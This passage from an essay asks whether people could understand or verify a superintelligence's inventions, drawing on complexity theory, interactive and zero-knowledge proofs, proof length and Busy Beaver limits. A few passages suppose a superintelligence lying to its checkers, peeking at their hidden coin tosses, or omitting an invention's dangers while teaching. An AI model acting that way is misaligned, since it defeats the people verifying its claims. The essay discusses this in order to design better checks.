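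But Hofweber's hypothesis is good news for anyone trying to understand an invention. He suggests that our facts may be closed under explanation, so that if we can represent a fact, we can also represent what explains it. We can certainly represent the fact that an engine runs. Hofweber (2018), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, accordingly recommends humility in metaphysics but not in ordinary inquiry. McGinn has to disagree, since he thinks that we can represent both pain and the brain but not what connects them. (Hofweber has since moved further from McGinn. According to the abstract of Hofweber's 2023 book, human minds constrain what facts there are. Eklund (2025), in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, a review of the book, calls it impressive and notes that its case rests mainly on an argument about language.)

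McGinn's evidence was that consciousness deeply baffles people. This is weak evidence, because people have also been baffled by problems they later solved. Cognitive closure would be easier to detect from outside, as we detect it in rats, and a superintelligence could give us something like an outside view.

A colour-blind person can show that two colours differ without being able to see the difference. Suppose a red card and a green card look identical to them. They can mark the backs, shuffle the cards out of sight, and ask a friend which is which. If they do this ten times, a friend who is only guessing has about a one in a thousand chance of being right every time. Similarly, engineers could give a superintelligence pairs of designs that looked equally good by every human standard and ask which would work. If it was always right, it would be relying on some difference that people had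 missed, though perhaps one they could learn.

Finding out whether people could learn a superintelligence's idea would take a long teaching experiment. The superintelligence could write an explanation for researchers to give to a different AI that lacked the idea. If that AI went on to solve new problems of the same kind, the explanation must have been good enough for at least one reader. People could then study the same text with all the time, tools and teachers they wanted. If their results on new problems improved slowly with study, the obstacle would be the amount of learning required. If they could recite every step but still did no better than chance, however long they studied, it would start to look likely that human minds can't hold the idea.

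The experiment could never fully prove that no human mind could hold an idea, because someone might still find a better way to explain it. One person learning the idea would be enough to disprove the claim. It would also be hard to know when to stop looking for a better explanation. Mathematicians calculated with Bombelli's imaginary numbers for 225 years before Wessel thought of drawing them on a plane.

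## Is following an invention easier than making it?

Wessel's picture of imaginary numbers was far harder to find than it is to learn, and many other inventions are also easier to learn than to find, though the difference is smaller. An inventor has to search through possibilities that mostly don't work, while someone learning the invention only has to follow the one that did. A maze with 30 forks and two ways on at each has over a billion possible routes, but a visitor with a list of 30 turns can get through it. So people might be able to follow a superintelligence's inventions even if no human would ever have found them.

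Factoring shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to make 8,051. Trying 2, 3, 4 and so on takes 82 divisions to reach 83, the first number that divides it exactly. Trying only prime numbers takes 23. If a friend suggests 83 and 97, checking them takes one multiplication.

There is also a trick for factoring 8,051, which is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always splits into a product, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who spots this hardly has to search at all and can explain it to the friend in a minute. But the trick is quick only when the two factors are close together, and for most large numbers the search remains long.

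Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which a careful person could do in a day or two. Recovering those two numbers from their product by trial division could take about 10¹⁰⁰ divisions. A computer doing a billion billion divisions a second would have made almost no progress by the time the last stars burned out. In 2020 a team used a faster method to factor a 250-digit number, but the computation took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core.

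### Quick to check, slow to find

Computer scientists compare problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, n, which might be the number of digits. They consider a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial* time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

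Aaronson defines two classes of problem in these terms in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). *P* is roughly the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, such as multiplication. *NP* is the class of problems for which some method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution is to find. Factoring, jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku on grids of any size belong to NP. Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check a proposed answer by solving the problem themselves.

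A famous open question is whether NP also contains problems that are not in P. Aaronson wrote that essentially all experts work on the assumption that it does. He suggested that if P and NP were the same, it would be as if anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel raised much the same question in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. He asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Checking a finished proof is quick, but searching for one by trying every possibility can take too long. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand 0s and 1s, and the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer could try them all. Gödel saw that a fast method would let machines replace mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

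If P and NP differ, some problems have solutions that anyone with a computer could check, but no efficient method can solve those problems in every case. If a superintelligence found a solution to one, people could quickly confirm that it was correct. If P and NP were the same and somebody found a practical method, people could use ordinary computers to find whatever they could check. That would include proofs and any design for which they could write a quick test, so a superintelligence would have little left to find first in those fields.

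A belief that P and NP differ doesn't show that a superintelligence would get ahead of us, because the same limit would apply to it and to us. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that AI could not race ahead because some computational problems are so hard. One of his examples was predicting how a protein folds, which can become exponentially harder as the protein gets longer.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that complexity classes are a poor guide to practical gaps between minds. They describe how the work grows as a problem gets larger, in the worst cases and usually when the answer has to be exact. Real cases are often easier, and an approximate answer is often good enough. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of most proteins well without simulating how they fold. Complexity classes also leave out fixed factors, so two minds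 can face the same growth in work even if one does each step a million times faster.

Branwen's best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. In the worst case, a long list is impractical to solve exactly. Yet researchers have found the exact answer for a list of 85,900 cities, and for a map of 1,904,711 cities they have found a tour within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest. Branwen also quotes Aaronson's remark that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect methods than evolution gave us, not the ability to solve every NP problem.

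A solution that complexity theory classes as easy to check can still be impossible to check in practice. A check that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as easy because n¹⁰ is a polynomial, but for an input of size 1,000 it would take 10³⁰ steps.

### Questioning a wizard

Anyone can check the length of a travelling salesman's route by adding up the distances. Checking that no shorter route exists is much harder, because the claim covers every other route and no obvious short list of facts rules them all out. People would want to check many claims of this kind about an invention, such as that no setting of an engine's controls will make it explode.

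In the 1980s computer scientists discovered that a checker can become convinced of many such claims by questioning a prover, in an exchange called an *interactive proof*. The checker is usually described as King Arthur, who has ordinary computing power, and the prover as the wizard Merlin, who can compute anything but may be lying.

Aaronson describes an example from Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson. A *graph* is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if sliding the dots of one around, with the lines still attached, can make it match the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, but sliding the dots can't turn one into the other. Arthur can't try every rearrangement of 10,000 dots, because the number of rearrangements has over 35,000 digits.

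Suppose Merlin claims that two graphs of this size are different. Arthur privately tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its dots, and asks Merlin which graph the result came from. If the graphs are different, Merlin can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, and Merlin can only guess, however powerful he is. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. This is the same test as the one with the red and green cards, with Arthur in the place of the colour-blind person.

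Aaronson points out that the test also relies on a physical assumption, that Merlin cannot see into Arthur's study. If he could, he could name the right graph every time even if the two were the same. People who tested a superintelligence this way would have to keep the coin toss off any computer it could reach.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several other computer scientists, proved that two classes of problems, *IP* and *PSPACE*, are the same. IP is the class of problems for which Merlin can convince Arthur of the right answer by responding to his questions, when Arthur has only polynomial time and a coin to toss. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time.

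In the board game Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Working out who will win from a given position if both play perfectly is a PSPACE problem. Experts believe no efficient method can do this on boards of every size, which would mean that Arthur could not find the answer alone on a large enough board. Playing against Merlin wouldn't help, because Merlin could probably beat him even from a losing position. But Arthur can become almost certain of the answer by asking Merlin the right questions.

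The method turns the claim into arithmetic. Suppose each letter in a formula can be 0 or 1, and Merlin claims to know the sum of the formula's values over every combination. With 300 letters there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many for Arthur to add up. A formula with only two letters, x + 2y + 3xy, shows how he would catch a lie. Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true total is 9. Suppose Merlin says the total is 10.

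1. Arthur asks Merlin to add up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but to leave x as a letter. The honest answer is 5x + 2. That gives 2 when x is 0 and 7 when x is 1, which makes 9, so it would expose the lie. Merlin therefore answers 6x + 2, which gives 2 and 8.
2. Arthur picks a random number from 0 to 999 for x, say 37. Merlin's formula gives 224, while the true one gives 187. Merlin now has to defend a new lie, that the two values for x = 37 add up to 224.
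3. Merlin gives a formula in y to support this, and Arthur picks a random number for y as well. No letters remain, so Arthur puts both numbers into the original formula himself and finds that Merlin's answer is wrong.

Merlin goes undetected only if one of his false formulas agrees with the true one at the number Arthur happens to pick. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so his chance is at most one in a thousand each time. Other formulas may give curves, but these also cross only a limited number of times. With 300 letters, the conversation takes 300 short rounds, and Arthur picks from a much larger range of numbers. Shamir's proof needs further steps to cover games such as Hex, but Arthur catches Merlin in the same way.

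A superintelligence would not have Merlin's unlimited computing power, so it might know that a claim was true and still be unable to answer Arthur's questions about it. Arthur also needs a precise claim to check. If engineers couldn't define a safe engine mathematically, they couldn't turn the claim that an engine is safe into arithmetic.

### Certain but none the wiser

When Merlin passes the test with the shuffled graphs, he only tells Arthur which graph Arthur started with, which Arthur already knew. Arthur becomes as certain as he likes that the graphs are different, but he doesn't learn any of the differences between them. He can't convince anyone else either, because he could have written the record of the conversation himself. Computer scientists call this a *zero-knowledge proof*, a proof from which the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true.

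Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that any statement with an ordinary written proof also has a zero-knowledge proof of similar size, provided that certain kinds of encryption are secure. This time the prover needs only the written proof. Aaronson imagined someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2011, and who feared that experts would steal the credit.

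The prover writes the proof in a formal language and has a computer convert it into the solution of a puzzle. One suitable puzzle is to colour the dots of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The conversion guarantees that this particular graph has such a colouring only if the proof exists. The prover then swaps the colours at random, so that every red dot might become blue, and seals the colour of each dot in its own envelope. (In practice the envelopes are encrypted messages.)

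A sceptic chooses one line, and the prover opens the envelopes at its two ends. The sceptic sees two different colours but learns nothing from which two they are, because the prover swapped the colours at random. For the next round, the prover swaps the colours again and uses new envelopes. A prover without a proof would have to leave at least one line with the same colour at both ends. If there were 1,000 lines and the sceptic chose among them at random, that prover would survive a single round at most 99.9 per cent of the time, and 10,000 rounds at most about one time in 22,000.

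By the end, the sceptics would be sure that a proof existed, but they would know only its maximum length. They would have checked the result without following any step of the proof, and more rounds would not help them understand it any better.

People can also understand a proof that turns out to be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Heawood still used the idea behind the argument to prove that five colours are enough, and the first correct proof for four colours, in 1976, developed that idea further.

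A person could quickly check even a billion-page proof without understanding it. Aaronson describes a proof format in which a reader can become confident that the whole proof is correct by checking 10 or 20 randomly chosen bits, each a 0 or a 1. A computer can convert any formal proof into this format.

There are good mathematical reasons to expect that people could check many things they could never have found, but no comparable theorem shows that people could understand those things.

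### Could somebody teach us?

Optimists expect that, if somebody taught them, people could understand a cure for ageing or a *von Neumann probe*, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds and sends them on to other stars. They compare this to explaining a nuclear bomb to someone from the sixteenth century, who knew about guns but lived before Newton. That person could learn how the bomb worked, even though the lesson wouldn't save their country in a war against the modern United States.

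Sceptics object that the average person in those days was illiterate and could do little arithmetic. Optimists answer that we could test this now by paying for someone who grew up without schooling to study up to university level. They accept that a day's visit to a nuclear plant would not be enough, and that the pupil would need textbooks that broke down each important concept and a teacher who wanted to explain.

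A better objection from sceptics is that examples like a self-copying spacecraft and a cure for ageing assume the conclusion, because we can already imagine them and describe them in our own terms. A real cure might look more like a random series of actions that happened to work. Computers win some chess endgames this way, with long sequences of moves in which nobody can find a plan.

The optimists reply that computers solved those endgames by trying every possibility, and nobody can invent a spacecraft that way. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so even a superintelligence could not try them all. It would need something to guide it at each major step, such as a theory or a good rule of thumb, and it might be able to teach us that theory or rule.

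This reply is strong because it treats the difficulty of the search as a reason to expect an explanation. But something can guide a search well and still be hard to explain. A chess master's feel for a position narrows the search for a good move, and the master often can't put that feel into words. A superintelligence might likewise be guided by a network of a trillion numbers that it couldn't explain.

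The optimists' case is also stronger for the probe than for the cure. In the 1940s von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. The machine carries a description of its own parts, builds whatever the description specifies, then copies the description and puts the copy into the new machine. Anyone who understands this has grasped the main idea of the probe, though a real one would also need mines and factories. A cure for ageing would have to work in a body that no engineer designed, and it might depend on thousands of interacting molecules without any main idea.

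### An air conditioner in the Middle Ages

Yudkowsky has a well-known example of an invention that its audience could not understand. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, he imagined going back to the Middle Ages and showing people how to cool a room. They might understand a system of wet towels, because evaporating water cools a room much as sweat cools the skin. But a design with a compressor would look no more likely to work than "drawing a mystic pentagram".

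He used the example again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), this time with people of the thirteenth century. Even if they saw the correct design in advance, he wrote, they would not understand why the air came out cold, because the machine exploits laws of physics they don't know.

That is probably true of people who have only the design. But they lack a law of nature, which a teacher could demonstrate with things they had or could make. If someone drives a tight plunger hard into a closed tube, tinder at the bottom catches fire, because squeezing air heats it. If someone boils water in a glass flask, takes it off the fire, corks it and pours cold water over it, the water inside starts to boil again, because the steam condenses, which lowers the pressure and therefore the boiling point. A bright pupil who had seen both demonstrations, and already knew that a wet towel cools as it dries, could probably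 follow the whole cycle of an air conditioner within a few days.

Discovering all this took far longer. According to Wikipedia's *Air conditioning*, in 1758 Benjamin Franklin and John Hadley cooled a thermometer to −14 °C in a room at 18 °C by repeatedly wetting its bulb with ether and letting the ether evaporate. In the early 1820s Michael Faraday found that liquefied ammonia could chill air as it evaporated. Perkins patented his refrigerating machine in the following decade, more than five centuries after Yudkowsky's imaginary demonstration.

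Yudkowsky allows that such things might be teachable. In the conversation that MIRI published, he said that a textbook from 60 years in the future on how to build an AI that did only what its makers wanted might not be very complicated. He worries more about whether people can judge a plan before acting on it. *AGI Ruin* argues that humans can't inspect a powerful AI's plan and tell whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world that we only partly understand. If we could foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, he wrote, the AI would have to be "much weaker than humans in that domain".

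This is too strong as a general rule. An AI that could factor any 400-digit number would be far better at factoring than we are, yet we could check each answer with a single multiplication. But that check covers everything we want to know about the factors, and no single test covers everything we want to know about a machine. After a week of lessons on pressure and boiling, the medieval pupil would know nothing about the ozone layer and might approve an air conditioner full of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage it. A lesson on why an invention works can omit its dangers, and a dishonest teacher could omit them on purpose. Arthur's questions protect him against a liar in a way that ordinary lessons do not.

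### How much teaching would it take?

The air conditioner is an easy case because the pupil lacks only a few facts and can see each one demonstrated. The main idea of a nuclear bomb is also quick to explain. An atom splits and sets off two more, and about 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. But a child with no schooling would need about 20 years of education to follow the design in detail.

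Suppose an invention depended on a new science that took ten years to learn. Someone who had mastered present-day physics by 30 would be ready to study the invention at 40. If it depended on five such sciences, they would be 80. Somewhere between one and five, teaching would stop being much use to any one person. A team could divide up the subjects, but its members would have to take one another's parts on trust. Better teaching would also help. Schools now teach teenagers calculus, which was once at the frontier of mathematics.

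Some optimists concede that a person from 1500 might be able to learn the science of 2000 while a person from 2000 could not learn the science of 2500, because progress may speed up. Unlimited time would solve this in principle, but Branwen doubts that this matters much. *Complexity no Bar to AI* says that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but that no such ant will ever exist, and it is unclear how it would have learned to use the notebooks. A person who needed 500 years of lessons would be in much the same position.

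Unlike the medieval pupil, physicists already know the basic laws that govern ordinary matter on Earth, so a new engine or medicine would be unlikely to depend on an unknown one. It would more probably exploit patterns we haven't noticed in complicated things such as cells and brains. Some of these may be as simple as the link between pressure and boiling point, and a good teacher could demonstrate them in a day. Others may be thousands of separate facts about particular molecules, with no law to teach, so a pupil would have to learn each fact separately.

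## When does an explanation become too long to follow?

The plateau objection can also be a claim about length. A person could read a book of thousands of separate facts about molecules, but some of a superintelligence's explanations might be far too long for anybody to study, even if every page were clear and used only ideas people can understand.

A rough upper limit on the length of an explanation is what one person could work through in a career. Someone who studies for 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 hours. If they work through every step of a technical text, they might manage two pages an hour, which makes 160,000 pages in a career, or 400 books of 400 pages each.

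The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, has one of the longest proofs that mathematicians have written by hand. About a hundred authors spread it over some 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages. Someone working full time and reading two pages an hour could finish it in under four years, though hardly anyone has tried. At that rate, a billion pages would take 6,250 careers. The rate is only a guess, but even at twenty pages an hour, it would take 625 careers.

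### Four things at a time

An explanation's page count doesn't measure how hard it is to fit the parts together. People can keep only a few things in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven, but in 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that it is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. The items are *chunks*, meaning anything a person already knows as a single unit. For someone who has heard of the FBI, the letters F, B and I are one chunk instead of three.

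Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can relate to one another. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. Two variables then interact, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. If that difference between flavours is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact. Halford's team gave bar charts of such patterns to 30 people who were used to interpreting data. They did clearly worse with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. They had trouble thinking about all the relations together, even though the charts were in front of them and they didn't have to remember the numbers.

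With practice, people can fit more into each chunk. Around 1980 a student, S.F., spent over 200 hours practising repeating strings of digits, and increased the number he could repeat from seven to about 80. He was a keen runner, so he remembered 3492 as a mile time of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, and then grouped the times. With letters, he could repeat only about six.

An explanation that takes a page for a specialist may therefore take a chapter for a beginner, and a physics student spends much of ten years learning the right chunks. But S.F.'s running times were no help in remembering letters. A superintelligence's new science might also require new chunks, and learning them would take up some of the same 80,000 hours.

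### Strings with no shorter description

How short an explanation can be depends partly on what it describes. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. If the digits came from rolling a ten-sided die, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself could print them.

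A counting argument shows that most strings are like the dice rolls. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand 0s and 1s. Programs are also strings of 0s and 1s, and only 2⁹⁹⁰ − 1 of them have fewer than 990 digits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be printed by a program at least 11 digits shorter than itself.

Most strings of characters have no description much shorter than themselves, and if inventions were like that, people would find them very hard to understand. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) gives the example of the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half would produce the second half. An invention made of such details would be as hard to summarise as the phone book.

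But an invention has to work, and its inventor has to find it. Salamon and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible worlds. A method does well in our world only because it suits the patterns here. They infer that if a general intelligence succeeds at many tasks, those tasks must share some regularities. A superintelligence that kept producing good engines and medicines would be using such regularities and could try to teach them to us. There might be too many to learn, but the counting argument gives no reason to expect that.

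An explanation can also leave out most details. An exact description of a refrigerator would give the position of every molecule, and almost none of that information could be compressed. Nobody needs it, because the refrigerator works equally well if the molecules are somewhere else.

Kolmogorov complexity also measures the amount of information in a string but not how hard it is to understand, as earlier researchers quoted in Yampolskiy's own survey point out. A string can have a very short program and still make no sense to anyone.

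### Perfect play without a plan

For chess positions with only a few pieces left, computers have worked out perfect play and stored it in *endgame tables*. The program that builds a table starts by listing every checkmate. It then finds the positions from which a player can reach one of these in a single move, and marks them as wins in one move. It marks a position as lost if every possible move leads to a position already marked as a win for the opponent. It keeps working backwards until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws.

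There are more than 400 trillion chess positions with seven pieces, counting the kings, and the longest forced win among them takes 549 moves. People can use the table of solved positions to play perfectly, and can check that the program that built it followed the rules. But in the longest wins, nobody can say what most of the moves are for. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé compared playing through a 262-move win to receiving the meaning of life in Estonian, and felt that a grandmaster understood the win no better than a beginner.

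The whole table has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that generates it from the rules of chess by working backwards would fit on a few pages. The program can be this short because the computer does all the calculation. Anyone can learn why the table is correct, but people have no rule short enough to use at the board that would let them choose the right move without the table.

Some smaller endgames do have rules like that. With a king and pawn against a king, a player needs only a few ideas about which king controls the squares in front of the pawn. Other endgames are somewhere in between. Textbooks treated winning with a queen against a rook as routine, and in the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet $100 that he could do it against a computer that looked up perfect defensive moves in a table. He failed to win within the 50 moves he was allowed. After studying the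 computer's play for a couple of weeks, he tried again and won on the 50th move.

The 549-move win shows that a simple set of rules can produce something true and useful that people can't explain briefly, or at least haven't yet. It is also an extreme case, the longest win among trillions of positions. The optimists' reply about exhaustive search still applies, because a computer can try every position with seven pieces but not every possible engine.

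### A new idea can shorten a proof

The length of an explanation also depends on the concepts available in its language. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky recalls spending months as a child trying to solve a Rubik's Cube that someone had taken apart and put back together in an unsolvable position. A complete search would have covered about 43 quintillion positions. A person who knows about *parity*, which concerns whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, can recognize many such positions as unsolvable after inspecting the Cube once.

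Logicians have measured how much the length of a proof can depend on the language it is written in. A *first-order* language allows general statements about individual things, such as people or numbers, but not about sets of them. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) considers a room of 100 people, each of whom lives in exactly one house on a street of 99. At least two must share a house. Someone who can talk about numbers and sets can prove this in a few lines. In a first-order language that mentions only people and houses, Ketland estimated that the shortest proof would probably exceed 100 million symbols. At 3,000 symbols a page, that is over 33,000 pages, or more than eight years of the reader's budget.

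In a *second-order* language, one can also make general statements about sets of things, and in a third-order language about sets of sets. In 1936 Gödel published a *speed-up theorem* comparing each of these languages with the next. For any computable rule that turns one length into a larger one, infinitely many statements have a short proof in the higher-order language, while their shortest proof one order down is longer than the rule gives. If the rule is 2ⁿ, for example, some statement has a proof of length n in the higher-order language but only proofs longer than 2ⁿ in the lower-order one. Moving up one order makes it possible, in Gödel's words, "to shorten, by an extraordinary amount, infinitely many of the proofs already available".

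George Boolos's "A Curious Inference" (1987) gives an example that uses a table of numbers. The first row lists the even numbers. Every later row starts with 2, and each entry gives the position in the row above where the next entry is found. In row 3, for instance, the third entry is 16, so the fourth entry is the number in the 16th position of row 2.

| | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place |
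|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 2s |

A tower of three 2s means 2 to the power of 2², which is 16. A tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

The two main premises of Boolos's argument are that the number 1 has a certain property and that whenever a number has it, so does the next one. He concluded that the number in the fifth place of row 5 has the property. Most people see at once that this must be right. But a proof in a standard first-order system has to, in effect, count up to that number: 1 has the property, so 2 has it, so 3 has it, and so on. Boolos showed that such a proof would need at least as many symbols as the last number in the table above. In a passage quoted in *Boolos's Curious Inference in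 Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025), he said that no "actual or conceivable creature or device" could ever write it down. So a superintelligence limited to that language couldn't prove the conclusion either.

In a second-order language, the proof takes less than a page. It starts with two definitions: a set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and the number after each of its members, and a number is *reachable* if it belongs to every inductive set.

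1. Row 1 has only reachable numbers in its reachable places, because it starts with 2 and goes up by 2 each time.
2. If this is true of one row, it is true of the next. The next row also starts with 2, and each further entry comes from looking up a reachable place in the row above.
3. So it is true of every row up to the fifth, and the number in the fifth place of row 5 is reachable.
4. The numbers with Boolos's property form an inductive set, so every reachable number has the property.

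Nobody has to know how big the number is. Boolos also thought that, since we recognise so easily that the conclusion follows, our minds can't be working through the first-order steps.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, limit the huge lower bound to systems that don't allow *cuts*. A cut is a general result that one proves once and then uses. They add that allowing cuts wouldn't help here, because the result needed is about properties in general and a first-order language can't express it.

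Some of the same researchers had already given the problem to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed rules. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports that the provers failed on their own. After people supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of when an entry in the table is reachable, several provers found the intermediate results and the short proof without further help. One combined definition was also enough, and one prover then finished in a few milliseconds.

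The provers needed an idea that a person could write on one line. People might need the same kind of help from a superintelligence. If the right definitions could shrink a billion pages to a hundred, it could give us those definitions. But Gödel's theorem covers infinitely many statements, not all of them, and it doesn't provide a way to find the shorter proof. Some long arguments may stay long in every language, and we would still have to learn each new language.

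### Limits that every mind shares

Some limits apply to a superintelligence as much as to us. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that covers ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements without a proof. Gregory Chaitin later found a version about Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Almost all long strings have high Kolmogorov complexity, but for any such set of sound axioms there is a limit that nobody can use the axioms to prove a particular string exceeds.

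Suppose someone could prove that a particular string had no program shorter than a billion digits. A program could then go through every possible proof in order, stop at the first one that establishes this about any string, and print that string. It would need to contain only the axioms, the rules for checking a proof and the number one billion, which would take far fewer than a billion digits. It would therefore be a shorter program for a string proved to have none, which is a contradiction, so no such proof can exist.

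If a superintelligence gave us an explanation longer than a certain length, it couldn't prove that no shorter program would generate the same text. Even if it were quite sure that it had found the shortest version, a shorter one might still turn up.

The Busy Beaver numbers, which give the longest that a machine of each size can run before stopping, are another shared limit. The proof for five states also shows how people can manage a huge number of cases. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a formal proof, one that a computer can check step by step, covering 181,385,789 machines. The team wrote "deciders", general methods that each settle whether many machines stop, so nobody had to read the machines one by one. A person can learn how a decider works. One machine, Skelet #17, needed its own article and almost 7,000 lines of formal proof. In July 2026, according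 to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), researchers using Anthropic's Claude finished translating the whole proof into a second proof-checking language.

Nobody knows the sixth number. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a contributor called mxdys raised its lower limit twice within nine days in June 2025. That limit now exceeds a tower of 2s whose height is the last number in Boolos's table. Between 8 and 30 September 2026, the count of machines left to settle fell from 964 to 797, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) credits much of that month's progress to AI.

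One of these machines, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. This gives 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding the sixth number requires solving a problem like this, which resembles the notoriously difficult Collatz problem. A child could understand the question of whether Antihydra ever stops, but neither people nor AIs have answered it.

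For large enough machines, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the Busy Beaver number. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes a machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory and stops only if it finds one. If set theory could prove the Busy Beaver number for machines of that size, one could run the machine for that many steps and see that it didn't stop. This would amount to a proof, within set theory, that set theory is consistent, which Gödel showed is impossible unless set theory is inconsistent.

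In May 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia described a machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour set theory can't settle, and by the end of that month Stefan O'Rear had found one with 748. People working with ChatGPT and Claude brought the record down from 335 to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest such machine has between 6 and 215 states, and every larger size also includes one. Aaronson (2025) suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the smallest might have only 7, 8 or 9 states. A superintelligence could settle the behaviour of more machines by adding axioms, but if it could give us good reasons to believe them, we could add them too.

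Salamon and colleagues discuss a similar limit on prediction. For some physical processes, there may be no faster way to find out what happens than to let the process run. If an invention depended on one of these, a superintelligence would have to build it and watch what happened, as we would.

A superintelligence would have an advantage over us on problems whose solutions exist and are within its reach but are too long for people to follow. An example would be a proof of a trillion steps that no one can shorten. A larger memory would help greatly with such a proof, although it gives a superintelligence no advantage on problems like the halting problem.

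### Must some explanations be incomprehensible?

Yampolskiy, who used the hierarchy of machines against Egan's conclusion, also argues from length. He claims that advanced AIs will make some decisions that they can't explain accurately, and that people won't understand some of the explanations they can give. In his example, a bank's AI decides on a mortgage by weighing 100 facts about the applicant. If it lists all 100 with their weights, the explanation is accurate but useless. If it mentions only the two most important, it leaves out 98 facts that also counted and might have changed the result. Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable. (His acknowledgements end with a joke that his paper is both.)

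The mortgage example describes a real trade-off. Some decisions depend on many small factors and have no main reason, so a short explanation of them will be wrong in some cases. But Yampolskiy defines both of his impossibility results in terms of explanations that are "100% accurate". By that standard nobody understands a refrigerator, since every explanation of one leaves out what the individual molecules do. An engineer doesn't need that detail to repair a refrigerator, redesign it or say what would make it dangerous.

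Yampolskiy's main mathematical argument is the counting argument, which proves that some strings have no shorter description, but not that an AI's decisions are among them. He expects the reply that an AI could stick to decisions it can explain, and objects that it would then have to pass over better ones. That is a fair point, but the loss might be small. A bank might give up very little by using ten facts instead of 100, and it can measure the loss.

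He also uses Gödel's theorem to argue that some decisions would have no explanation, treating decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. But an AI can't have proved a truth that has no proof from the axioms it is using. And if the AI reached a decision by guessing, the full record of its computation is still an explanation, though a very long one.

Yampolskiy predicts a further barrier for any concept that would take an IQ above 250, since no one has ever scored so high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure the difficulty of ideas, so we can't tell which concepts would need an IQ of 250. He concedes that it takes less intelligence to understand an algorithm than to create one, and that people and superintelligences might belong to the same class of machine "given infinite time". His remaining claim, about what people could understand in practice,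 is plausible, but how much it covers depends on how superintelligences build things.

### Would a vast mind build in separate parts?

Engineers make large machines understandable by dividing them into parts that affect one another only in a few known ways. Someone designing a refrigerator can choose a motor by its power and size without thinking about the magnets inside it. People have to work like this because they can think about only a few things at once. A mind that could think about a million things at once might not divide its inventions this way.

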